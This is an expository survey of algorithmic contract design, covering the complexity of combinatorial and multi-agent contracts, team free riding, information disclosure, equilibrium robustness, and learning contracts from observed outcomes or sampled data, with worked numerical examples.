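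They then raised the reward of one secret set slightly, so the share that induces it became the only optimal one. At any given prices, only about n² sets are close enough to the best set for the secret bonus to affect the answer to a demand query. Each query therefore tests at most about n² candidates, and finding the secret set takes exponentially many queries. This bound holds even if P = NP, because it counts queries rather than computing time.

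The version published at the SODA conference in 2026, *When Contracts Get Complex*, adds bounds for other combinations of rewards and costs. It also counts how many bits two parties must exchange if each holds part of the problem. It shows that finding the exact optimum again takes exponentially many supply queries when rewards are additive and costs are supermodular, meaning that each extra action costs more the more the agent already does. A supply query specifies a payment for each action and returns the set of actions the agent would choose given its costs.

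### Getting close to the best share

In the lower-bound construction, all the switching points are almost equally good, so the principal loses very little by missing the best one. More generally, she can come close to the optimum without finding the best switching point, because the chance of success never falls as the agent's share rises. If she keeps a fraction up to 10% below the best one, the project succeeds at least as often and she loses at most 10% of her profit. She can therefore try keeping 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³ and so on. In the first example, the best fraction to keep is 0.7. Her fourth try, 0.656, earns 0.46, compared with an optimum of 0.49.

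It is hard to know when to stop, because the best fraction to keep may be tiny, as in the equal-revenue setting. In the original scheme by Dütting and colleagues, the number of tries grows with the number of digits in the costs and probabilities. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* uses value and demand queries to remove this dependence for any reward function that never falls when the agent adds an action. Its method works when costs add up, and also when doing actions together costs less than doing them separately.

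Deng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs*, drop all assumptions about costs except that they are never negative, but require that the reward from two groups of actions together never exceeds the sum of their separate rewards. Their algorithm needs value queries and the agent's best responses. When rewards are additive, supply queries can provide the best responses. The algorithm first finds the agent's best response to a share of 1, which gives the highest possible welfare, W. The paper proves that W is at most n times the principal's best profit.

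This follows directly when rewards and costs are both additive. The welfare of each action is at most what the principal keeps at the share at which the agent starts taking it, so the total welfare W of n actions is at most n times the most the principal can keep. In the first example, W is 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.65, which is less than three times 0.49. Applying the earlier bound for linear contracts would mean treating each of the 2^n sets as an action, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

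Let a be the largest reward that any single action in the optimal set brings in alone. The best fraction to keep lies between W/(n²a) and W/a. The principal doesn't know which action brings in a, so she tries all n. With 20 actions and a tolerance of 10%, she needs 58 tries for each action, or 1,161 best-response queries in all. The number of queries becomes exponential again only if she wants errors as small as about 2^−n.

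| Reward function (costs add up) | Fast algorithm with value queries only | With demand queries as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes, ultra or supermodular | exact optimum | exact optimum |
| Submodular | no fixed fraction of the optimum, unless P = NP | within any ε, but the exact optimum takes exponentially many queries |
| Largest of several additive functions | no factor better than about √n, unless P = NP | within any ε, but the exact optimum takes exponentially many queries |

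### When the agent cannot find its best response

The results in the middle column of the table are hard to interpret because their optimum assumes an agent that always finds its best response. A principal who could answer demand queries would get within any ε of that optimum, so the hardness comes entirely from the agent's problem. If the agent can solve that problem, so can a principal with the same information and computing power. If the agent can't, the theorem compares her profit with what she would earn from a hypothetical agent that could. For the hardness to limit the principal but not the agent, the agent must have some advantage, such as knowing a shortcut for its own costs.

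Duetting and colleagues suggest that programmed agents may show a "hyper-rationality" that is harder to expect of people. A program can check all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 actions, but 60 actions have about 10^18 subsets. An agent with that many actions will probably use a shortcut such as the greedy rule, and the principal then needs to predict which actions the shortcut will select.

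In the example with two reinforcing actions, a greedy agent, which adds one action at a time and stops when the next one would not raise its payoff, does nothing at a share of 1/6, so the principal gets nothing instead of 0.5. She has to offer a half share to get this agent to work, which leaves her with 0.3. The agent's error can also help her. In the example with the large task, a greedy agent switches to that task at a share of about 0.42, while an agent that found its best response would wait until 0.75.

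Deng and colleagues allow for an agent whose choice earns it up to τ less than its best payoff. A variant of their algorithm guarantees the principal at least (1 − ε) times the optimum, minus 3τ/ε. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, she loses at most 10% of the optimum plus 0.03. The guarantee is useless for the agent that adds one action at a time, because that agent still does nothing at a share just below one half and misses a payoff of almost 0.2.

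A principal who can't predict or see which actions the agent takes may still be able to observe their effects. The original approximation scheme needs only the chance of success at each share she tries, which she can estimate by offering each share many times if the job recurs often enough. The scheme then brings her close to the best share for the agent she actually has, even if that agent uses a shortcut to choose its actions, provided that a larger share never makes success less likely.

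## Contracts for teams

When one agent takes several actions, a single share of the reward motivates all of them. If a different agent takes each action, the principal has to pay every agent separately out of the same reward. An agent with a 20% share also collects 20% of whatever the others produce, even if it does nothing. Economists call this free riding, and Holmstrom brought it into contract theory with a 1982 paper on moral hazard in teams.

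In the combinatorial agency model of Babaioff and colleagues, each agent has its own task, and working makes the agent more likely to complete it. A fixed rule determines whether the project succeeds, based on which tasks succeed. An AND rule requires every task to succeed, and an OR rule requires at least one. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) allows any relationship between the set of agents that work and the project's chance of success, as long as extra work never lowers that chance.

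### The cheapest shares

Each of n agents either works, at a cost of c_i, or shirks for free. If S is the set of agents who work, the project succeeds with probability f(S). If nobody works, it fails. As in the previous section, success is worth 1 and failure nothing. On success, the principal pays agent i a share α_i, whether or not that agent worked.

The agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If agent i in S shirks while the others work, the chance of success is f(S∖{i}). As with a single agent that can only work or shirk, it is willing to work if its share is at least its cost divided by the difference its work makes:

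α_i ≥ c_i / (f(S) − f(S∖{i})).

This difference is the agent's marginal contribution. The principal pays the minimum share to each agent in S and nothing to the others, so she keeps

g(S) = (1 − Σ_{i∈S} c_i / (f(S) − f(S∖{i}))) × f(S).

The principal can induce any set of agents to work as long as each member with a positive cost contributes something, whereas she cannot always induce a single agent to take a given set of actions. She therefore needs to find the set S with the highest g(S).

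Suppose two agents look for a fault in a program. One agent alone finds it with probability 0.5, and both together find it with probability 0.8.

| Cost per agent | Who works | Share per working agent | Principal keeps | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | one agent | 12% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.06 | both | 20% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.09 | one agent | 18% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.09 | both | 30% | 0.32 | 0.62 |

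If each agent's cost of effort is 0.06, the principal hires both agents. At 0.09 she hires only one, although the second would add 0.21 to welfare. To get both to work at the higher cost, she would have to give each a 30% share of the reward, because each adds only 0.3 to the chance of success when the other is working. An agent with that share could shirk and still collect 0.15 on average from its colleague's work, so she would have to leave each agent at least 0.15 after its cost. If a single agent could do both searches, a 30% share would be enough to get it to do so, and the principal would keep 0.56 on average.

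The loss is greater in larger teams. Suppose ten tasks each add 0.1 to the chance of success and cost 0.01, so that doing all of them creates welfare of 0.9. One agent would do them all for a 10% share, leaving the principal 0.9. Ten agents with one task each would also need 10% apiece, which leaves her nothing. She does best by hiring five of them and keeping 0.25.

### Finding the best team

The rewards in the ten-task example are additive, meaning that each agent contributes the same amount whoever else works. Even then, finding the best team is NP-hard. Suppose each agent's cost is the square of its contribution. Its share then equals its contribution, so a team whose contributions add up to w leaves the principal (1 − w)w, which is highest at w = 0.5. With contributions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, she hires the first two agents and keeps 0.25. With contributions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, no team's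 contributions add up to exactly 0.5, and she keeps at most 0.2475. Finding out whether any team's contributions add up to exactly 0.5 is the subset-sum problem from the previous section. But she loses little if the total is slightly off, and a fast algorithm can get as close to the optimum as she likes.

Emek and Feldman showed in 2012 that the same is true of the OR rule. For the AND rule, Babaioff and colleagues found a fast algorithm for the exact optimum.

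Gross substitutes rewards are easy to handle with one agent but harder with a team. In *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) study agents who are matched to jobs in the best possible way, with at most one agent per job. If one agent drops out, others may have to change jobs, so an agent's marginal contribution depends on the whole team. They prove that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. The practical loss may be small, since the teams that are hard to tell apart in their proof differ by less than 0.1% of the principal's profit. Close approximation is possible if agents fall into groups and only the best few in each group count. The principal then never needs a redundant agent, and the reward from a team without redundant agents is the sum of its members' individual rewards.

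### Prices for submodular teams

For submodular rewards, Dütting and colleagues found the first fast algorithm that guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum. It also works for XOS rewards, where the reward function f is the maximum of several additive functions, if it can use demand queries.

In both cases, the members' marginal contributions add up to at most f(S). Given this limit, the shares have the smallest total when the contributions are proportional to the square roots of the costs, and that total is at least (Σ√c_i)²/f(S). The shares of a profitable team must total less than 1, so Σ√c_i must be less than √f(S). Ten agents with costs of 0.01 reach this limit exactly, which is why they left the principal nothing. The algorithm uses the limit to set prices:

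1. Guess the best team's chance of success, F, by trying a range of values.
2. Give each agent a price of ½√(c_i F) and make a demand query. The best team's prices add up to at most F/2, so the query returns a team with a chance of success of at least F/2. Each member contributes at least its price, because otherwise the query would have left it out.
3. This team may succeed much more often than F, in which case its members' contributions can be too small compared with the reward they share. Remove agents until the chance of success is at most F/32, while keeping every remaining agent's contribution at no less than half its earlier value.
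4. Each remaining agent now contributes at least √(2c_i f(U)), where U is the remaining team. The shares therefore add up to at most a half, and the principal keeps at least half the reward.

Step 3 is easy for submodular rewards, because removing an agent never lowers the others' contributions. With XOS rewards, removing an agent can lower them, so the proof needs a scaling lemma. The algorithm repeatedly removes the agent whose contribution has shrunk most relative to its original value. The lemma shows that at some point the team has about the right chance of success and every remaining contribution is still large enough. The algorithm also checks each agent alone, in case one agent produces most of the reward.

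The original guarantee was a factor of 258, or about 0.4% of the optimum, and 642.7 for submodular rewards with value queries alone. In September 2026, Feldman and colleagues reduced these factors to 3.287 and 6.128 for submodular rewards. Two months later, *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.311 with value queries alone, which guarantees the principal about 43% of the optimum. The algorithm repeatedly removes weak members and refills the team within a cost budget. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed precision but rises steeply as the precision increases.

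For submodular rewards, no algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 1.03 without making exponentially many value and demand queries. This bound holds even if P = NP. The proof uses a secret group of k agents among 5k. Any team of k agents succeeds with certainty, but the members of the secret group have larger marginal contributions when they work together. The principal keeps 0.79 if she hires the secret group and about 0.75 if she hires a typical team of the same size. Most queries give no information about who belongs to the group. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger had already ruled out a factor of 1.42 for algorithms that use only value queries, unless P = NP.

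### When small differences in reward matter

Payments depend on differences between values of the reward function f, so two nearly identical functions can lead to very different profits. Dütting and colleagues show this for subadditive rewards, where two groups together never produce more than the sum of what they produce separately. In their construction, one secret team of just over half the agents produces slightly more than other teams of its size. With 10,000 agents, its reward is 105 instead of 104. That extra 1 doubles each member's marginal contribution from 1 to 2, which halves the share of the reward each member needs. The principal keeps about 52 with this team and at most 5 with any other.

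A demand query rules out only a small fraction of the possible secret teams, so no algorithm that makes a polynomial number of queries can guarantee a factor better than order √n. Hiring the best single agent guarantees a factor of n. With 10,000 agents, the reward function in this proof is within 3% of a submodular one, so a principal who estimates f from data can't rely on approximate submodularity for a better guarantee.

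| Reward function | Fast algorithm with value queries only | With demand queries as well |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | as close as she likes | as close as she likes |
| Submodular | factor 2.311, but not below 1.42 unless P = NP | factor 2.311, but not below 1.03 |
| XOS | factor n, but not better than order n^(1/6) | constant factor |
| Subadditive | factor n, but not better than order √n | factor n, but not better than order √n |
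| Supermodular | no finite factor, unless P = NP | no finite factor, unless P = NP |

### Agents that need each other

When rewards are supermodular, contracting with one agent who chooses several actions is easy, but contracting with a team is harder than any of the cases so far. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues, 2023) represents the agents as points in a network. Each link between two working agents adds the same amount to the reward, so an agent's marginal contribution is proportional to its number of links to the other working agents.

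Suppose each link is worth 1 and each agent's cost is 2/3. (Dividing these values and costs by the number of possible links turns the rewards into probabilities.) Three agents with links between every pair produce 3, and each adds 2 through its links, so each needs a third of the reward and the principal keeps nothing. Four such agents produce 6, and each adds 3. Their shares add up to 8/9, so the principal keeps 1/9 of 6, or 2/3. If a fifth agent with only one link to the group joins, it needs two thirds of the reward, and the team becomes unprofitable.

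At this cost, the principal can make a profit only if the network contains four agents who are all linked to one another. With other costs, she needs a larger fully connected group, and deciding whether a network contains such a group of a given size is NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the optimal profit would find a profitable team whenever one existed, so it would also solve this problem.

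The profits in the proof can be very small, of order 1/n², so a principal who accepts a small absolute loss can do better. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any fixed ε of the optimum when rewards come from a network and all costs are equal. They leave open whether such an algorithm exists for supermodular rewards in general.

Submodularity appears to make the team problem manageable. Ultra reward functions, which were easy with one agent in the previous section, need not be submodular. For teams with ultra rewards, Feldman and colleagues prove that no algorithm making polynomially many queries can guarantee better than an exponentially large approximation factor.

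### What to tell the team

A principal often knows more about the job than the agents do. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, she chooses both how much to reveal and how much to pay. She commits to a rule before she learns the facts, and the rule sets what she will announce publicly and what shares the agents will get with each announcement.

Suppose the program with the fault has two parts, and each agent specialises in one of them. The specialist in the faulty part adds 0.6 to the chance of success and the other agent adds 0.2. Effort costs each agent 0.06, and the fault is equally likely to be in either part. If the principal doesn't reveal which part is faulty, each agent expects to add 0.4 and works for a 15% share, so the principal expects to keep 0.56. If she does reveal it, the specialist in that part works for 10%, but the other agent needs 30%. Keeping both agents then leaves her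 0.48, while dismissing the second leaves her 0.54, almost as much as staying silent does.

Dütting and colleagues prove that, for submodular rewards, full disclosure always earns at least three quarters of what the best mix of disclosure and pay would earn. If an agent's true contribution is a fraction t of what it would expect without disclosure, it needs 1/t times its usual payment share. The principal could keep her average payment share the same by retaining the agent with probability t and otherwise dismissing it. She would then lose, on average, t(1 − t) times the expected contribution, which is at most a quarter of it. Because the expected contributions add up to at most the team's chance of success, these losses total at most a quarter of that chance. Dismissing one agent also never raises the share another needs. The proof replaces the random dismissals with a fixed rule that does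 at least as well.

This bound also applies to partial disclosure, because whatever the agents believe after a hint, telling them the rest costs the principal at most a quarter of her profit. The factor of 4/3 is exact for large teams in which a different agent is the most useful in each situation. For a single agent that either works or shirks, it falls to 9/8. Revealing everything and then running the 2.311 algorithm guarantees a factor of 3.081 against the best mix. Dütting and colleagues first proved a weaker constant themselves, then used language models to help tighten it.

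When agents need each other, dismissing one can make the others useless, and the bound fails. In the paper's example, two agents have costs of 2 and 4, and two situations are equally likely. If the agents know which situation they are in, the principal must give up the whole reward to get both to work, and she can't profit from hiring either alone. If she doesn't tell them, the required shares are 6/19 and 28/41, which add up to just under 1. Her profit rises from zero to about 0.009, on an expected reward of 7.33. The ratio between the two profits is infinite, but the gain is so small that this example alone is weak evidence that a principal with a complementary team should withhold information.

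### When the agents play a worse equilibrium

That last contract also has an equilibrium in which both agents shirk. Neither would earn enough by working alone to cover its cost of effort, so if each expects the other to shirk, both do, and the principal gets nothing. Most results in this section assume that when a contract has several equilibria, the agents play the one that is best for the principal.

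The assumption matters little when rewards are submodular and each agent's only choice is whether to work. An agent contributes more when fewer colleagues work, so a share slightly above the minimum makes working its best choice whatever the others do. In the first example, with a cost of 0.06, raising both shares from 20% to 21% makes both agents work in every equilibrium and costs the principal 0.016.

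When agents' efforts are complementary, a contract that makes it an equilibrium for everyone to work can also have an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. Suppose two agents each control one of the reinforcing actions from the previous section, which cost 0.05 each and succeed with probability 0.1 alone and 0.6 together. If each agent gets a 10% share, both working is an equilibrium, and the principal keeps 0.48. But an agent that works alone earns only 0.01 on average, less than its cost of 0.05, so both shirking is also an equilibrium. To rule that out, the principal has to give one agent just over 50%, so that it works whatever the other does, and the other just over 10%. She then keeps a little under 0.24, compared with 0.48 under equal shares, and pays identical agents very differently.

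Agents that can talk to each other might avoid the bad equilibrium. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) studies a different team model and argues that communication makes it implausible for agents to settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. In the example, both agents earn 0.01 if they both work and nothing if they both shirk, so they would agree to work. But at these shares, an agent that is certain its colleague will work is indifferent between working and shirking, and any doubt makes it prefer to shirk. If the principal pays each agent 15%, an agent works as long as it thinks its colleague is at least 58% likely to work. The principal then keeps 0.42 if both work.

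The principal may also prefer equilibria in which the agents randomise, or follow private recommendations that depend on each other. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) shows that for submodular and XOS rewards, these equilibria improve on the best ordinary equilibrium by at most a constant factor. For submodular rewards, a fast algorithm can find a contract that earns a fixed fraction of the optimum in every equilibrium of this broader kind.

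### Many actions for each agent

If each agent can also choose among many actions, its best choice may depend on what its colleagues do, and a slightly higher share no longer removes that dependence. For submodular rewards, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives an algorithm that uses value and demand queries to find a contract under which every equilibrium earns a fixed fraction of the optimum.

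Feldman describes the main step, in which the principal starts from a contract with one good equilibrium, doubles every share and adds a little more. In any equilibrium of the new contract, the chance of success is at least half that in the good equilibrium. If it were lower, some agent would gain by adding the actions it took in the good equilibrium, since the agent's doubled share would more than cover their cost. The principal can afford this only if the original shares add up to less than a half.

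*Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) proves that when each agent can take several actions, XOS rewards no longer allow a constant-factor approximation, even with demand queries. In the proof, the principal should concentrate the work on a few agents, because one share motivates all of an agent's actions. A demand query ignores which agent owns each action, so it typically returns a plan in which many agents take one action each. For submodular rewards, the paper shows that the principal can get a constant fraction of what the best equal-pay contract would earn.

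*Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions* (2024) lets the principal randomise over contracts. An algorithm can then find the optimal randomised contract quickly relative to the size of a table that lists every combination of the agents' actions, but this table grows exponentially with the size of the team.

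## Learning a good contract from observed outcomes

The algorithms in the previous sections use the agents' costs and chances of success, or answers to queries about them, as input. A principal without this information can only post a contract, see how the work turns out and adjust the contract for the next job.

The standard version of this problem has T rounds. In each round the principal posts a contract, and a new agent arrives with a type drawn from a fixed distribution she doesn't know. The agent chooses the action that is best for it under that contract. She sees the outcome but not the agent's type or action. Rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1, and her regret is measured against the best single contract within those limits. This is a bandit problem, in which the learner sees results only for the option she tries. Here each possible contract is an option, so there are infinitely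 many.

The usual way to deal with infinitely many options is to try only a grid of them. That works if each option earns about as much as its neighbours on the grid, which is often not true of contracts.

### Which small changes are safe

Under (0, 0, 3), the optimal contract in the worked example, the agent takes action 3 and the principal keeps 3.5. If she cuts the prize to 2.99, the agent switches to action 2 and she keeps about 2.5. A grid that contains 2.99 but not 3 would give her a poor estimate of what the best contract earns.

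With a linear contract, the principal can avoid a sudden drop in profit by rounding the agent's share up because, as Dütting and colleagues explain, such drops occur only when the share falls. If rewards are at most 1, raising the share by ε costs her at most ε.

With general contracts, paying the agent more can reduce what the principal keeps. If she raises the payment for the middle outcome from 0 to 0.1, the contract becomes (0, 0.1, 3). The agent then prefers action 2, and she keeps 2.45 instead of 3.5.

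Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, identified a direction in which the principal can always adjust a contract safely. For each outcome, she raises the payment by a small fraction α of what she would have kept, as in the earlier method for uncertain costs. The agent can then switch only to an action that was at least as profitable for the principal under the old contract, so she keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of her old profit.

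### Learning the best share

For linear contracts, the principal can use a grid of shares spaced ε apart. Rounding the best share up to the next grid point loses her at most ε a round, or εT in total. She also loses profit while learning which of the 1/ε shares on the grid is best. A standard method is to always offer the share with the highest score, which is its average profit so far plus a bonus that shrinks as she tries it more often. With this method, she loses about √(T/ε) in total from learning. The two losses are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), so regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

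With a million rounds, the grid has about 100 shares and the average loss is of order 0.01 a round. The bound Zhu and colleagues prove on the total loss, including its constant and logarithm, is about 48,000, or 0.048 a round.

No method has a better rate in general. Suppose 100 shares all earn the same except one, which earns 0.01 more, and the principal doesn't know which one it is. Because outcomes are random, the principal needs about 10,000 tries of a share to notice the difference, and about a million to check them all. Zhu and colleagues show that this can happen even with two outcomes and one type of agent, if the agent has many actions.

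### Learning general contracts

Ho and colleagues, who first posed the problem, divided the space of contracts into boxes and split the promising boxes into smaller ones. They described each contract by its increments, which are how much more it pays for each outcome than for the next worse one. Every box has a lowest corner, where all the increments are smallest, and a highest corner, where they are all largest. They assumed that for any two effort levels, one is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of quality or better, and that the same one is ahead at every level. Larger increments then raise both the expected value of the work and the expected payment. The requester's expected profit from any contract in the box is therefore at most the value at the highest corner minus the payment at the lowest, and at least the value at the lowest corner minus the payment at the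 highest. She can estimate both limits by offering only the two corner contracts, and she splits the box when the gap between the limits is large compared with the sampling error.

This saves many rounds in easy cases. In one of the paper's examples, workers choose between high and low effort and their costs are spread smoothly. Regret is then of order T^(3/5), while a fixed grid can't do better than T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is about 4,000 with this method and 32,000 with a fixed grid. The method also doesn't need workers to choose perfectly, as long as a larger increment for some level of quality makes them more likely to reach that level.

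Its guarantee covers only a list of candidate contracts, such as those that pay in whole cents and never pay less for better work. Ho and colleagues could not say in general how much worse the best contract on the list might be than the best contract overall.

Zhu and colleagues closed that gap with the safe direction described above. Their candidate contracts lie along straight lines leading to the contract that gives the agent the whole reward. If the principal moves about ε along a line, she can tolerate an error of only about ε² in the line's direction. With m outcomes, she needs about (1/ε)^(2m−1) candidates, and regret is of order T^(1−1/(2m+1)). That exponent is close to 1 even for moderate m, so the average loss falls very slowly.

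In September 2026, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong settled how fast regret must grow in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*. With m outcomes, the best possible regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

### How the best rate is reached

Adding the same amount to every payment does not change which actions the agent likes best. Only the m − 1 differences between payments matter, so the problem has one dimension fewer than it seems to. This reduction does not remove the jumps in profit.

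Suppose a task is worth 1 and succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works and 30% if it shirks, and work costs the agent 0.25. The agent works if the prize for success is at least 0.5. At a prize of 0.5 the principal keeps 0.4 on average, but at 0.499 the agent shirks and she keeps only about 0.15. Ai and colleagues describe each contract by the sum of its prize and the success rate it produces. The sums for these two contracts are 1.3 and 0.799, which are far apart even though the prizes are almost equal. Because a higher prize never lowers the success rate, contracts with similar sums must have similar prizes and similar success rates, and so earn the principal similar amounts. The same idea works with more than two outcomes because payments and probabilities still move together on average.

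The principal doesn't know the success rates, so she can't calculate which prize gives a sum of 1.3. Instead, she runs a separate search for each target sum on a grid. After each round, she adds the prize to the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the total is above the target, she lowers the prize; otherwise, she raises it. These changes get smaller over time. With a target of 1.3, the search settles near a prize of 0.5. If the prize falls below 0.5, the success rate drops to 30% and the rule quickly raises it again. A second procedure, based on the same kind of score as before, decides which search to continue in each round.

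The grid has about (1/ε)^(m−1) targets. Balancing the two losses as before gives ε = T^(−1/(m+1)) and hence the rate. The matching lower bound again uses a hidden contract that is better by ε. It could be in any of about (1/ε)^(m−1) places, and checking each takes about 1/ε² rounds, so the principal needs about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds to find it.

The method requires observing which outcome occurred, because the profit alone is not enough. It also requires the agent to break ties by a rule that does not depend on past rounds.

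### Counting the outcomes

Zhu and colleagues also stated a lower bound, T^(1−1/(m+2)). With m = 2 this would be T^(3/4), which is larger than the T^(2/3) that Ai and colleagues achieve, so the two results can't both be right if m means the same thing in each.

The conflict comes from whether m counts the null outcome, which is worth nothing and results from doing no work. Ai and colleagues count it, and so does the main text of Zhu and colleagues. But the proof of Zhu and colleagues' lower bound uses m outcomes plus the null outcome, for a total of m + 1. Ho and colleagues also leave the null outcome out of their count. If M is the total number of outcomes, Zhu and colleagues' lower bound becomes T^(M/(M+1)), which is the rate of Ai and colleagues.

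Ai and colleagues found a second problem in that proof when there are more than two outcomes in total. The agent is supposed to choose the hidden good action at every contract in a small box. At one corner, though, choosing it loses the agent a little on every payment difference, and together these losses exceed the one-time discount that makes the action attractive, so the agent chooses something else. Their construction avoids the error because it defines the region by the total loss.

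The table counts all outcomes, including the null one, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Outcomes | Zhu and colleagues' method | Best possible | Average loss after a million rounds, at the best rate | Rounds needed for an average loss of 0.01, at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(4/5) | T^(2/3) | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 10 | T^(20/21) | T^(10/11) | 0.28 | 10^22 |

At a billion rounds a second, 10^22 rounds would take about 300,000 years. The constants ignored in this estimate make the problem worse. For ten outcomes and a million rounds, the grid that Ai and colleagues prescribe has about 35 trillion targets, so the principal could not try each one even once.

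A more detailed grading scheme therefore has a drawback when the principal does not know the probabilities. Holmstrom showed that additional information about the agent's action can make both parties better off, but a principal who has to learn what each grade indicates may still do better with pass or fail than with ten grades. Ai and colleagues leave open how to weigh this drawback against the benefit of more information.

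### What makes learning faster

In the hard cases behind the lower bound, the agent has a different action for almost every small range of payments. Real agents may have far fewer actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) reports that Bacchiocchi and colleagues achieve regret of order m^n·T^(4/5) when there are m outcomes and the agent has n actions. The exponent of T does not depend on the number of outcomes, but it is lower than in the general bound only if there are more than four. The factor m^n can also be large. With ten outcomes and three actions it is 1,000, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 10^15.

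A good contract is also easier to learn when outcome distributions are well behaved. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that costlier actions never lower the chance of reaching any given level of quality, and that effort has diminishing returns. The agent may have infinitely many actions but only one type. The principal offers threshold bonuses, which pay a sum r if the outcome reaches a set level. The agent raises its chance of reaching that level until a further increase would cost more than it adds to the expected bonus. By varying r, the principal learns how the agent's cost rises with the chance of success. Because returns diminish, this cost curve bends in only one direction, so a few points are enough to estimate the rest.

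She then posts the contract that is best according to her estimates, made slightly more generous to allow for errors. Either she earns about what she expected, or the agent has taken an action unlike any she has seen, which she uses to improve her estimates. She can see a new kind of action only a limited number of times, and the total number of rounds is polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision.

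Chen and colleagues pointed out that the earlier general bound, from Zhu and colleagues, is weak. With ten outcomes, it exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T passes 10^54, even if its unstated constant is 1. The method of Chen and colleagues also has a high exponent. Poiani and colleagues give its regret as about m^(11/21)·T^(20/21) for m outcomes, so its exponent on T is lower than that of Ai and colleagues only with more than 20 outcomes. Its clearer advantage is that the other factors in its bound grow slowly with m.

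All these learning results assume that the principal never pays more than the highest reward. Chen and colleagues also found that, when the highest reward is 1, the best contract under this cap earns almost 0.5 less in some settings than the best contract without it. A principal with low regret may therefore still be far from the optimum of the earlier sections, where a contract could pay a huge prize for a rare outcome.

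Rates are fastest when the principal knows nearly everything except one number. Poiani and colleagues study an agent who either works or shirks. The principal knows how likely each outcome is in both cases and how much effort work takes, but not the agent's cost per unit of effort. The agent works if the average pay for working exceeds the average pay for shirking by at least the cost of working. The principal therefore only has to choose this gap, and a linear program finds the cheapest payments that produce it. A slightly larger gap can be much more expensive once payments for the most informative outcomes have reached the maximum, so the grid of gaps to try must be adapted to these changes rather than evenly spaced. With such a grid, regret is of order T^(2/3) for any number of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses the order in which agents of different types arrive.

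If the same type arrives every round, regret falls to order √T. In the example with success rates of 80% and 30%, the principal can offer a prize of 0.6 for ten rounds and count the successes. Six or more suggest that the agent worked, with less than a 5% chance of error, so she tries a lower prize next. If there are fewer, she tries a higher one. Each test halves the range that can contain the smallest prize that gets the agent to work, and she eventually settles on a prize slightly above her estimate. Tests take much longer when effort is hard to detect. Telling a success rate of 51% from one of 50% equally reliably would take about 27,000 rounds, and the √T guarantee has to cover such cases too.

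Bernasconi and colleagues allow any number of actions but assume that unit costs are not too concentrated in any narrow range. The principal again groups agents with similar costs. Her regret is then of order T^(3/4), and she can find a contract within η of the best. The number of rounds this takes is about 1/η⁴ times a polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes.

| What the principal can rely on | Regret, apart from logarithms |
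|---|---|
| Nothing, but she compares herself with linear contracts only | T^(2/3) |
| Nothing, with m outcomes | T^(m/(m+1)) |
| The agent has n actions | m^n·T^(4/5) |
| One type, better outcomes from costlier actions, diminishing returns | m^(11/21)·T^(20/21) |
| Types differ only in unit cost, and no narrow range is too common | T^(3/4) times a polynomial |
| Two known actions, types differ only in unit cost | T^(2/3) |
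| Two known actions, one fixed unit cost | √T |

Most of these results also assume that the task stays the same. In *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the tasks vary, but the principal sees a description of each one before offering a linear contract, and the outcome reveals which action the agent took. If every round were identical, her regret over T rounds would grow only like log log T, which is about 2.6 for a million rounds. With varying tasks, three actions are enough to force regret of order T^(1/4), or about 32, because some tasks include a good action whose cost she already knows. The agent keeps choosing that action, so she learns nothing about the one she is unsure of.

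### Learning from records

A principal may instead have data on past agents before she offers a contract. In a framework that Dütting and several co-authors published in 2025, she knows the costs and outcome probabilities of each agent in a random sample. She can work out what any contract would have earned with each of them, and picks the contract with the highest average earnings. This contract may happen to suit the agents in the sample but not those she meets later.

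That danger depends on how flexible the available contracts are. The framework measures flexibility by the pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number d of agents for whom the principal can set individual profit targets such that, for each of the 2^d subsets of these agents, some available contract meets the targets for exactly the agents in that subset. A sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough to find a contract within ε of the best available one, with probability 1 − δ.

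Linear contracts have a small pseudo-dimension. As the agent's share rises, an agent with n actions switches action at most n − 1 times. Between switches, the principal's profit falls linearly, so it crosses a target at most once. With d agents, the pattern of met and missed targets therefore changes at most d(2n − 1) times. For the pseudo-dimension to reach d, all 2^d patterns must appear, so d grows at most logarithmically in n and is at most 14 with 1,000 actions.

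*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* removes even this dependence. A sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough for any number of actions, and no method can manage with a smaller one, up to a constant factor. The proof uses the fact that the agent's expected reward never falls as its share rises. The reward may jump thousands of times, but the jumps total at most 1, so a modest number of well-chosen shares can represent all the others. The estimates are accurate for every share at once, so the principal can compare any two.

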